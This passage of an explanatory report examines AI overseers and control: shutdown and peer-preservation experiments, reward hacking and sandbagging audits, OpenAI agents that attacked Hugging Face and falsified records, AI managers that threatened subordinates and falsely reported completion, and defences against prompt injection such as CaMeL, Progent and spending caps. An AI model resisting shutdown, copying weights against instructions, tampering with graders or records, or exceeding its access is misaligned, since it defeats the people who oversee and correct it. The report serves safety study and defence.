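Some of the models' behaviour in the original tasks could have an innocent explanation. In the server-clearing scenario, the company asked the model to delete files but did not forbid it to copy them first, and a careful employee might also back up a large file that would be hard to replace. Research on whether models resist their own shutdown gives this explanation some support. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind researchers traced such resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro to conflicting instructions. The model had to finish some maths problems and also allow a shutdown that would interrupt them, and it stopped resisting when the instructions made clear which took priority. But *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), which covers 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, reports that some models interfered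 with their own shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by Potter's team, tested clearer instructions for the peer scenarios. In one version, the company's policy stated that all files on the server, including model weights, were no longer needed and would be permanently deleted. In another, the user told the model not to transfer any files under any circumstances. The team concludes that models resist the shutdown of others "in defiance of user instructions". Some copying evidently continued under the explicit policy, because the team ran a further control to see whether models would also rescue a valuable customer database. This makes misunderstanding a less likely explanation and suggests that an operator should not rely on a written instruction to keep a grader honest.

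The trust scores are another artificial element. Few companies would give an evaluator a file about its past games with the system under evaluation, and a model may treat such a prominent detail as a cue for how the scenario is meant to unfold. The follow-up included a version with a history of ordinary chats about topics such as weather and astronomy. It also included runs of the file scenarios in two commercial coding tools, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, though the company, the peer and the task were still invented. Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the peer's weights in these runs as well.

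Models may also have recognised that they were being tested. In 16 of the runs with commercial tools, agents inspected the supposed weights file and found that it consisted almost entirely of zeros. In two of these, the agent also found the script that faked the file's size. The agents showed no major change in behaviour, but 16 runs are too few to be sure. Test awareness could raise the rates if a model plays along with a dramatic story, or lower them if it behaves unusually well because it suspects an evaluation. The replicators suggest the second effect as one possible reason why larger models showed less protection.

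Using an LLM to score the results is less of a concern here because both teams used GPT-4.1-mini mainly to extract the reported grades and identify refusals. Ordinary code checked whether a model had changed the shutdown setting or copied the weights, so the most striking results do not depend on another model's judgment. The replicators also checked a sample of 50 LLM scores by hand.

Song told Kahn that her team does not know why models behave this way. Possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overgeneralised rule against causing harm, and a genuine drive to preserve other models. According to Duke University's *I'm Sorry HAL, I Can't Say That* (2026), the researchers stress that the behaviour does not imply sentience or "friendship". Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute, who was not involved in the research, told Wired that the term "model solidarity"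 is too anthropomorphic.

Models can also treat one another harshly. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) tested AI managers whose subordinate model refused to complete a task. All the managers from developers other than Anthropic escalated to threats, and Grok and Gemini also falsely reported that the task was complete. Anthropic's models did neither. A manager that misreports a result to its user fails as an overseer, even if it shows no loyalty to its subordinate.

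OpenAI's internal agents helped one another when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which is some evidence of unauthorised cooperation outside the laboratory. The experiments on overseers show only that information about who faces shutdown can change an AI overseer's verdict, sometimes drastically. The published rates are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Can operators detect or prevent it?

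*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) borrows a remedy from financial regulation and proposes overseers with no stake in the reward that the other agents pursue. This removes the incentive in Christiano's cookie example, but it may not stop peer-preservation, because the graders in Potter's scenarios had nothing to gain from inflating a score.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found that warning models they were under observation generally reduced collusion only marginally in simulated market decisions. In one condition, telling an agent that the company would monitor its thoughts led to significantly more collusion, without noticeably changing how suspicious its written reasoning looked. This is a reason not to rely on written reasoning alone, although it can be revealing. When Kimi K2.5 protected a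 peer in the replication, its reasoning almost always acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and offered a justification.

Some researchers instead try to detect collusion with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) shows that the probes' apparent success on existing tests is mostly misleading. Researchers usually create collusion by instructing models to collude, and the probes mostly detect the instruction. With better controls, no monitor yet identifies the decision to collude at a low false-alarm rate. Future tests still need to cover collusion that arises without instruction, as the protection in Potter's experiments did.

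An operator can fairly easily withhold the information that leads a grader to protect another model. Drexler's recommendation to limit what each system knows applies here too, even though there is no bargain to disrupt. A grader that sees only numbered answers, without their author or the consequences of a low score, does not know of any peer to protect. The operator can test this by giving the grader the same answers with and without the shutdown policy and comparing the scores. Withholding this information is harder when the overseer has to investigate a whole system, because the records it needs may show which model it is examining and what is at stake. Models can also sometimes recognise their own writing. When the answers have a fixed key, as with the maths questions Potter's team used, ordinary code can mark them, so a model's leniency cannot affect the scores.

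## How well do AI overseers perform in practice?

Shared blind spots and biased verdicts would matter less if AI overseers still caught most misconduct. The best overseers do well when tested on records of agents' work in which people have already labelled the misconduct.

### What the best overseers catch

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a collection called MALT of transcripts of AI agents working on its benchmark tasks. In October 2025 human reviewers labelled some of the transcripts for misbehaviour, and METR tested whether AI auditors could find the same cases. A year later Hall and Thompson reran the tests with two of METR's original auditors and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

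The auditors looked for reward hacking, which is cheating to get a high score without doing the task, and sandbagging, which is deliberately performing below one's real ability, for example to hide a dangerous skill. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program for a contest problem but instead changed the grading function so that any program would pass. Every auditor classified this as reward hacking, as did the human reviewers.

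The sandbagging result is harder to interpret. In most of these cases, researchers had told a model to sabotage the task and then removed the instruction from its recorded reasoning. A model that hides its ability without being told to may leave different traces. The test also scores auditors against human labels, so it doesn't penalize them for missing something the reviewers missed too. Hall and Thompson tried two further auditors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. A different prompt would probably have fixed this, but an operator who upgrades an overseer should still check that the new model will do the job.

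OpenAI has used an AI monitor to check real work by its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) summarises the company's account of the first five months, when the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs. It read the agents' reasoning and actions within 30 minutes of the end of a session and passed suspicious cases to people. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported themselves, and others they might never have noticed. After one alert, OpenAI rewrote an instruction that had encouraged an agent to work around an access restriction. Similar incidents then became less common but did not stop.

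Matching the employees' reports is a fairly easy test, because people report only what they notice. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many incidents the monitor missed. A review after the session also comes too late to stop something like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, though a company can use it to learn what to fix.

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues that AI can take over much of the work of making AI systems safe. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and reading most of its transcripts. The team's best overall measure of a model's behaviour was automated auditing of the kind that Petri performs. Leike calls this measure "very imperfect" but useful, and models' scores on it improved a great deal during 2025. Some of the improvement could have come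 from models recognising the tests. But when the team removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, the model became less aware of being tested and behaved better.

Leike still plans, as he did at OpenAI, to have an AI system take over alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The model would only need to be as good as people at this research and trustworthy enough to do it well. He expects people to be able to check its work, because it would be working in their field at about their level. The model could then work out how to align its more capable successors. Leike acknowledges that his team made little progress in 2025 on "fuzzy" tasks, where results are hard to score, and he describes current work as "easy mode" because people can still understand what models produce.

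One reader objected that closely related models would make correlated errors, with no independent research groups to catch them. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times, but this would catch only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described a related problem to the publication Transformer. Training can teach models not to point out flaws in their own work, because admitting a flaw lowers their reward.

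Even so, these results support a serious objection to the principle that AI overseers need formal constraints. Hospitals use screening tests that miss some tumours, because the miss rate is known and the tests still save lives. People who approve an agent's actions aren't provably reliable either, and Anthropic's human testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than its monitor did. On this view, an operator should find out how often an overseer fails and how much harm each failure does, and require a formal constraint only where the harm is too great.

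### Rare misconduct and false alarms

When misconduct is rare, most of an overseer's alarms can be false even if it detects 80% of bad runs. Suppose an agent completes 100,000 runs and misbehaves in 100 of them. The overseer flags 80 of the bad runs. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless runs. The operator gets about 5,075 alarms, of which about one in 63 is real, and the other 20 bad runs raise no alarm.

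The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = db / (db + f(1 − b))

Here b is the share of runs that are bad, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. If half of the runs were bad, as they might be in a test set, 94% of the same overseer's alarms would be real. With one bad run in a thousand, only 1.6% would be. To make half of those alarms real, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.08% without losing any detection. But Hall and Thompson found a trade-off in practice. The harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sort through. They conclude that the auditors they tested are not feasible where catching nearly every case is very important.

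OpenAI's monitor evidently works at a much stricter setting. Even if "tens of millions" means only ten million runs, 1,000 moderate alerts is one alert per 10,000 runs. A 5% false-alarm rate would have produced about half a million false alarms. People can realistically review 1,000 alerts, but the 80% detection rate from the MALT tests doesn't show how much a monitor catches at such a strict setting.

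It also matters whether a false-alarm rate is per action or per run. The monitor in Claude Code wrongly flags 0.4% of actions. If an agent takes 100 harmless actions in a run, and the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%. This is tolerable when a false alarm only makes the agent try another approach, but it would be a serious burden if a person had to investigate each one.

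A second overseer can reduce the number of alarms a person has to check by reviewing only the runs that the first one flagged. In the original example, a second overseer with the same error rates and independent errors would flag 64 bad runs and about 250 harmless ones, so one alarm in five would be real. At five minutes per alarm, a person could check them all in about 26 hours instead of 423. But the two overseers together would miss 36 of the 100 bad runs. And if the same harmless runs look suspicious to both, the second overseer will clear fewer of them.

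Hall and Thompson consider AI auditors extremely useful for a different job, which is estimating how common bad behaviour is. An operator does not have to know which alarms are real to do this, because a simple formula corrects for the auditor's errors:

estimated share of bad runs = (share of runs flagged − f) / (d − f)

In the example, the overseer flags 5.075% of runs. The estimate is (0.05075 − 0.05) / (0.8 − 0.05) = 0.001, which is the true rate. However, its accuracy depends on knowing the false-alarm rate f precisely. If f were actually 5.1% and the operator assumed 5%, the estimate would be 233 bad runs instead of 100. The same mistake would hardly matter if a tenth of all runs were bad, since the estimate would be 10.1% instead of 10%. AI auditors are therefore well suited to measuring common problems, such as reward hacking in training, but much less suited to showing that a very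 rare problem is absent.

### AI agents investigate an attack by AI agents

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents in the test from one another, but about 1,200 ended up on a shared message board, where they looked for ways to cheat the test's automated scorer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to establish what had happened, which they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

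OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts alone to 10,000 novels. Three people who each read a novel a day would need nine years to finish. The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and these agents often managed further agents. The agents used roughly $400,000 in credits from OpenAI and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

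The investigators checked as much of this as they could by hand, but short extracts made little sense without their context, and the AI analysts' reports were long and often did not highlight the most important findings. They therefore had to accept much of the analysis without checking it.

Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. An AI search found 96 transcripts in which the attacking agents had falsified part of the record, but it missed several others that the investigators knew of. Estimates of how many agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts also varied with the definition used. Under a strict definition, at least 20% were. Earlier estimates used looser criteria, which also counted some tampering with the scorer, and came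 to about 50%.

The AI analysts also tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were reviewing. One described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. According to Albergotti, a second analyst then suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", a reference to the attackers' own message board.

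This resembles the leniency that models showed towards peers facing shutdown, but it may have a simpler cause. Agents often justify what they are about to do, and a model that summarises their transcripts may repeat those justifications. Anthropic avoids this problem in Claude Code by hiding the agent's prose from the monitor. Investigators cannot do the same if they want to know why an agent acted as it did.

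The investigators would have had more trouble noticing an analyst that was deliberately misleading them. GPT-5.6 Sol itself made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an internal research model made up nearly all the rest. The investigators worried that reading the transcripts might make their analysts more likely to side with the attackers. They found no case of an analyst lying, but they admit that they "were not robust" to this possibility and are not confident that they would have detected it.

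Some findings are more secure because the investigators could test them against a sample. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript each had come from, and found that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also checked their reconstruction of when each action took place against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Checks like these can expose a wrong answer whatever the analyst's motives, but there is no similar check for a summary of why hundreds of agents joined an attack.

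Greenblatt has half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". He and his colleagues believe that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. They also say that a similar investigation in the time available would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. That is a good argument for using AI investigators, since without them the team would have learned much less, but it does not apply to an overseer whose approval is final. The investigators expanded and revised their report after each of two return visits, but changing an approval after the agent has done damage would be too late to prevent it.

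The investigation also reveals a difficulty for Leike's plan, which expects people to be able to check an AI researcher of about human ability because they can understand its work. The investigators could understand the analysis, but they did not have time to read and verify enough of it. If AI systems produce research much faster than people can read it, people will face the same problem long before the research is too advanced for them.

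Anthropic's investigation of its own models went wrong at an earlier stage, in finding the transcripts to check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. After an AI-assisted search, the company checked about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in another set of transcripts with internet access, which the search had overlooked. Anthropic discovered the gap only while preparing records to share with METR.

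The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This process found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, although four cases are far too few to establish a low miss rate. An overseer's performance also depends on which transcripts it receives, not just how accurately it judges them. Even an auditor that made no mistakes would have missed the fourth incident in the original review, because nobody had given it the right transcripts.

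### What outside reviewers found

OpenAI's account of its monitoring described mostly what the monitor had caught. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, instead examined how much of the agents' activity the system covered and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert it. They spent three weeks with access to OpenAI's code, the monitor's prompts and about a dozen staff, and found new vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July 2026. OpenAI says it has since fixed all those that affect its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this, as Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) points out. The findings do not show that any agent exploited the weaknesses, but they make the small number of alerts less reassuring, since a monitor with gaps would also produce few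 alerts.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's case for the safety of its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment across many situations. Anthropic also expects its safeguards to prevent most of the catastrophes that misalignment could otherwise cause. The report includes Claude's review of this assessment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

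Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agree that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They give less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

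The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, since it began before the company gave METR staff wider access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. If the reviewers are right, the low risk is weak evidence of how well AI oversight works. As models become more capable, the main reason for confidence will weaken, and safety will have to depend more on monitoring.

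### When is a measured error rate enough?

An overseer's measured error rate is useful only if the test cases resemble the ones it will meet in use. Developers usually have no real attacks to test with before they deploy an agent, so they generate artificial ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. AISI considers it an unsolved problem to show that artificial attacks are representative of real ones.

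The overseer also has to behave the same way when its verdict has consequences, and the peer-preservation experiments give reason to doubt that it will. A figure that was accurate when measured can also go out of date. In a personal comment, AISI researcher Jordan Taylor described oversight as "pretty decent" at present, because people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, but warned that this may be the easy stage. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated.

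Relying on measured performance can still be reasonable where mistakes are cheap. Suppose a shop's refund chatbot makes 100 bad decisions a year, and each one the overseer misses costs $50. The expected loss is $10 a year if the overseer misses 0.2% of them and $1,150 if it misses 23%. The shop can accept either loss, so it doesn't need to know which miss rate is right. It can also count its actual losses and adjust.

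The calculation changes if a single miss could destroy the business. With 100 bad decisions and a miss rate of 23%, at least one miss is practically certain. Even with a miss rate of 0.2%, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%, if the misses are independent. The operator cannot rely on learning from experience, because the first miss could end the business. Even an excellent test result is therefore not enough, and the operator has to make the worst actions impossible or keep the agent from attempting them so often.

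## Can fixed rules limit what an agent or its overseer is able to do?

An operator can make the worst actions impossible by putting a simple program between the agent and everything it can affect. Security engineers call this program a reference monitor. The idea goes back to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force.

### A checkpoint for every action

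A reference monitor has to check every action an agent takes, be impossible for the agent to tamper with, and be small enough for people to verify. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor built this way for tool calls, the requests an agent makes to other software, such as an email program or a database. All tool calls go through the monitor, which runs as a separate process so that the agent cannot edit the monitor's rules. The rules are ordinary code with predictable results, and people can test each of the monitor's four layers separately.

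Asking a second model whether an action looks safe differs from enforcing a fixed rule, even if every action has to wait for the model's answer, because nobody can check in advance what the model will approve. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that the agent also influences what the model reads. Even a monitor that never reads the agent's prose, like the one in Claude Code, has to see the agent's commands, and a command can contain a misleading file name or comment.

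Some systems combine fixed rules with an LLM's judgment. In *AgentBouncer* (2026), fixed rules decide first, and an LLM decides only the cases they do not cover. The system checks the requests a running program makes to the operating system, so it can block a deletion hidden inside a harmless-looking script. However, only the fixed rules' decisions are predictable.

Making sure that every action passes through the monitor can be harder than writing the rules. *Governed MCP* (2026) first claimed that its monitor covered all 123 paths by which an agent could affect the system, but withdrew the claim after a later count found 59 paths, of which the monitor covered 43. An agent can do damage through a single uncovered path, as in the PocketOS deletion.

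A warning is also useless if nothing acts on it. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, examined five frameworks for building agents in which a model reviews the agent's plan for danger. In all five, the software recorded the warning and carried on. Wang separates two probabilities:

share of attacks halted = p_d × p_e

Here p_d is the chance that the reviewer flags an attack, and p_e is the chance that the software then stops. If p_e is zero, a better reviewer only produces a more accurate log. When Wang kept the same reviewers but made every flag stop the run, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 48.3% to 10.8%. The new rule also stopped 1.6% of harmless tasks. Most of the benefit of an AI overseer can therefore depend on one line of ordinary code that stops the run after a flag.

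### Why a 99% filter can fail

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. For example, an email might tell an assistant to forward the user's whole inbox. A common proposal is to have a second model screen the text first. In *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) argues that a filter that works 99% of the time is no good for security, because attackers will keep looking until they find the other 1%.

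If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With 500 attempts, the chance would be 99%. Real attackers can do better because they can learn from each failure and reuse whatever works. They can also address the filter directly. One attack that Willison quotes asks the "injection detector" to report that no injection took place.

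In Wang's standard test, one type of attack never succeeded once a flag stopped the run, but when an attacker could try eight versions, it evaded detection 58.9% of the time. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attacks broke one combination of AI-based defences every time and 12 other defences with similar ease.

Willison compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for something else, such as a name. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. If they do this correctly, the attack cannot work, and if they make a mistake, they know how to fix it. With an AI filter, nobody can tell whether a fix has worked.

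The argument depends on an adversary who keeps trying. A cooperative agent that makes occasional mistakes is not searching for the filter's weak points, and Willison accepts that a 95% effective filter may be good enough for some applications. But even an agent that isn't malicious may eventually find a route that a monitor wrongly allows, if it tries another one every time the monitor blocks it.

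### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, brings a similar separation to AI agents. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one that plans the task but never reads untrusted text, and another that reads untrusted text but cannot use tools. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains CaMeL with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

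1. The planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the contents as untrusted.
3. The reading model looks for Bob's address in the email. It can return only an email address, which the interpreter also labels as untrusted because it came from the email.
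4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy that allows email only to trusted recipients. If the address is not one the user already trusts, it can ask the user to approve the message.

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The planning model never reads the email, so its program won't include a step that forwards the inbox. But the instruction might still trick the reading model into giving the stranger's address as Bob's. Under Willison's original proposal, the reminder would then go to the stranger. CaMeL's developers discovered this flaw, and the policy check in CaMeL catches the wrong address.

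The labels record where each value came from and who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. When the program combines several values, the result inherits all their restrictions. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, a text based on both may go only to Bob and Carol. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft that uses the same principle.

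These checks limit where data can go and what it can trigger, but they do not make the content correct. Costa and colleagues note that a malicious email could still cause the reading model to write an empty summary. CaMeL also assumes that the planning model is trustworthy. If that model had harmful aims of its own, keeping it away from malicious emails would not help, although the policy on recipients would still apply.

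The design is harder to use with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. A policy can easily restrict a "send email" tool, but the effect of a click depends on what is under the cursor. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with branches for everything it expected to see on the screen. Attackers could not add new steps, but they could still steer the agent into a harmful branch, for example by disguising an advert as a cookie notice. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

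### How much usefulness is lost?

*SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks (30%). *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the original developers' completion rate as 67%, so how much CaMeL reduces task completion may depend heavily on the model and the set-up.

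FIDES also stopped every real attack on AgentDojo when its policies were on. Running on GPT-4o, it completed between 41% and 59% of the harmless tasks, depending on the type, while an unprotected agent completed between 70% and 99%. Many of the failures were intended. For example, some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent. A stronger model raised the completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

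Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also built FIDES, argue that such comparisons are unfair to fixed rules. In practice, many agents without these rules have to ask a person before every action that could do harm, but the usual tests count a task as complete no matter how many approvals it would need. With OpenAI's o3-mini and no approvals allowed, a plain agent completed 24.3% of the tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. A new version that told the agent about the rules, so that it could plan with them in mind, completed 59.1%.

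This is a good argument where approvals exist to stop attacks. But as Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge, the fixed rules cannot replace approvals meant to catch the model's own mistakes, such as misunderstanding a request.

### Rules that an AI can tighten but not loosen

CaMeL requires developers to build the agent around it. A rule language is easier to add to an existing agent, because it only has to check tool calls. In Progent (Shi, He et al., 2025), each rule allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows.

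The right rules depend on the task, so an LLM writes them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This would seem to bring back the original problem, since an attacker could trick the LLM into allowing a harmful action. Progent deals with this by comparing the old and new rules mechanically. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the old rules P allow, and A(P′) is the set that the new rules P′ allow, a change takes effect automatically only if:

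A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new rules must not allow anything the old ones blocked. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, looks for a call that only the new rules would allow. If it finds one, the change needs approval.

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, a messaging service, so the LLM proposes to allow reading emails and posting to Slack. This needs approval because it gives the agent new powers. When the agent finds out which Slack account should receive the summary, the LLM restricts posting to that account, which takes effect at once. If one of the emails then tricks the LLM into proposing to let the agent email a stranger, the solver will detect the new power and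 ask for approval again.

Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, ASB. It had little effect on how many harmless tasks the agents completed. However, the software in these tests automatically approved every change that gave the agent new powers, so the results show how well the LLM wrote rules but provide little evidence about the benefit of the solver. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every new power on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. This took little work because only 6% of the changes needed approval.

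*SecureClaw* reports worse security results for Progent. In its tests, at least 20 of the 629 attacks succeeded, although Progent completed 59 harmless tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL. Progent also cannot prevent harm through calls that the task requires. If a user asks an agent to buy a kettle, a seller could trick the agent into choosing a worse one, and the purchase would comply with every rule. The solver compares new rules only with old ones, so it cannot detect badly chosen original rules.

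*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which a rule can also make an agent ask the user or take a different action. One rule makes the agent ask before it transfers money to anyone outside the user's family. In tests with a household robot, rules written by the researchers stopped every hazardous task, such as pouring water on a laptop, while the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. But the researchers wrote those rules from descriptions of the hazards, so the tests do not show how the rules would handle unforeseen hazards. Rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote from a few examples caught 71% of the hazards.

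### Handing control to a simpler system

Blocking an action works only if doing nothing is safe, which it often isn't for a moving car or an aircraft. For such machines, control engineers use runtime assurance. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, runs the machine most of the time. A monitor tracks the machine's state, and a much simpler controller takes over if the machine gets close to a limit. Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller.

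The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. If the simple controller of a car just brakes, it must take over at this distance from a stationary obstacle or earlier:

distance = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the car's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the rate at which they slow the car. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the distance is 2 + 40 = 42 metres. If these figures are right, the car will stop in time whatever the complex controller does before the car reaches that distance, however badly its developers trained it.

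AgentSpec has a simpler version of this for self-driving cars. One of its rules changes settings such as the following distance when the vehicle in front is less than 10 metres away, but the usual controller keeps driving. The car obeyed the law in every test scenario with the researchers' rules, and in five out of eight with rules written by o1. With the same brakes as before, a car 10 metres from a stationary vehicle can stop in time only at speeds up to about 34 km/h. A full runtime assurance system would therefore make the threshold depend on speed.

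Shielding applies the same idea to individual actions. Engineers work out the states from which the machine can always stay safe, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to leave the machine in one of those states. Suppose a warehouse robot has 20% of its battery left. A delivery would use 8%, and the trip from there to the charger would use 15%. The robot could complete the delivery safely, but it would then have only 12% left and could not reach the charger, so the shield blocks the delivery.

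Both methods need a reliable model of what each action will do. Engineers can model brakes and batteries well, but nobody has a good model of how a customer will react to an email. A software agent can usually fall back on doing nothing, although stopping halfway through a database transfer could be worse than finishing it. The monitor in *Kairos* (2026) can instead hold back an action's effects pending further checks, so it does not have to choose immediately between blocking legitimate work and letting an attack through. If it later refuses the action, it has to notify the agent, which might otherwise continue as if the action had taken effect.

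### An AI overseer with a spending cap

Suppose that an AI agent proposes a company's payments and an AI overseer approves them. The company adds a fixed rule that limits the daily total to $10,000. If the company has already paid T dollars today and the agent proposes to pay x dollars more, the payment goes through only if:

the overseer approves, x > 0 and T + x ≤ 10,000

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how a monitor can enforce such rules. The monitor pauses the payment and calculates what the new total would be. It then either blocks the payment and keeps the old total, or makes the payment and saves the new one. If the company has already paid $7,000 and the overseer approves another $4,000, the monitor blocks the payment because the total would be $11,000. No explanation from the agent or the overseer can change this, because the monitor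 reads only the amount and whether the overseer approved it.

The total starts at zero each day, and the monitor blocks any payment that would take it above $10,000. The total therefore never exceeds $10,000, even if the overseer is wrong, colludes with the agent or is under an attacker's control. This holds only if every payment goes through the monitor, neither AI system can reset the total, and the monitor processes one payment at a time. If it checked two $6,000 payments at once while the total was still zero, both could pass. The condition x > 0 prevents the agent from entering a payment of −$5,000 to make room for a larger one.

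The rule still allows a good deal of harm. A corrupted overseer could approve $10,000 a day to a thief, or $300,000 over 30 days. It could even approve $20,000 within a few minutes, half just before midnight and half just after, unless the company applied the cap to every 24-hour period. It could also use up the cap on pointless payments so that the company could not pay wages due that day. The most that the company can lose in payments is:

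largest loss = daily cap × number of days before someone notices

If someone checks the accounts once a week and the company can afford to lose $50,000, the daily cap should be no more than about $7,100. If that is too low for the company's busiest days, the company could check the accounts more often and raise the cap.

More rules can reduce the remaining harm. The company could allow payments only to approved suppliers and require a person to add new ones. ToolFence, a system described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), enforces budgets and checks where sensitive values came from. Such a check could block a payment to an account number the agent found in an email. But if an approved supplier sends an inflated invoice with the correct account number, the payment will satisfy all these rules. The company then has to rely on the overseer to notice, and could lose up to $10,000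 a day if it doesn't.

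## Can an untrusted AI be made to prove that its work is safe?

A spending cap checks each payment as it happens. When an AI system's work is a program, the operator can sometimes rule out a failure before the program runs, by requiring a proof that no run can break a given rule. The AI system has to find the proof, which the operator then only has to check.

### Finding a proof and checking one

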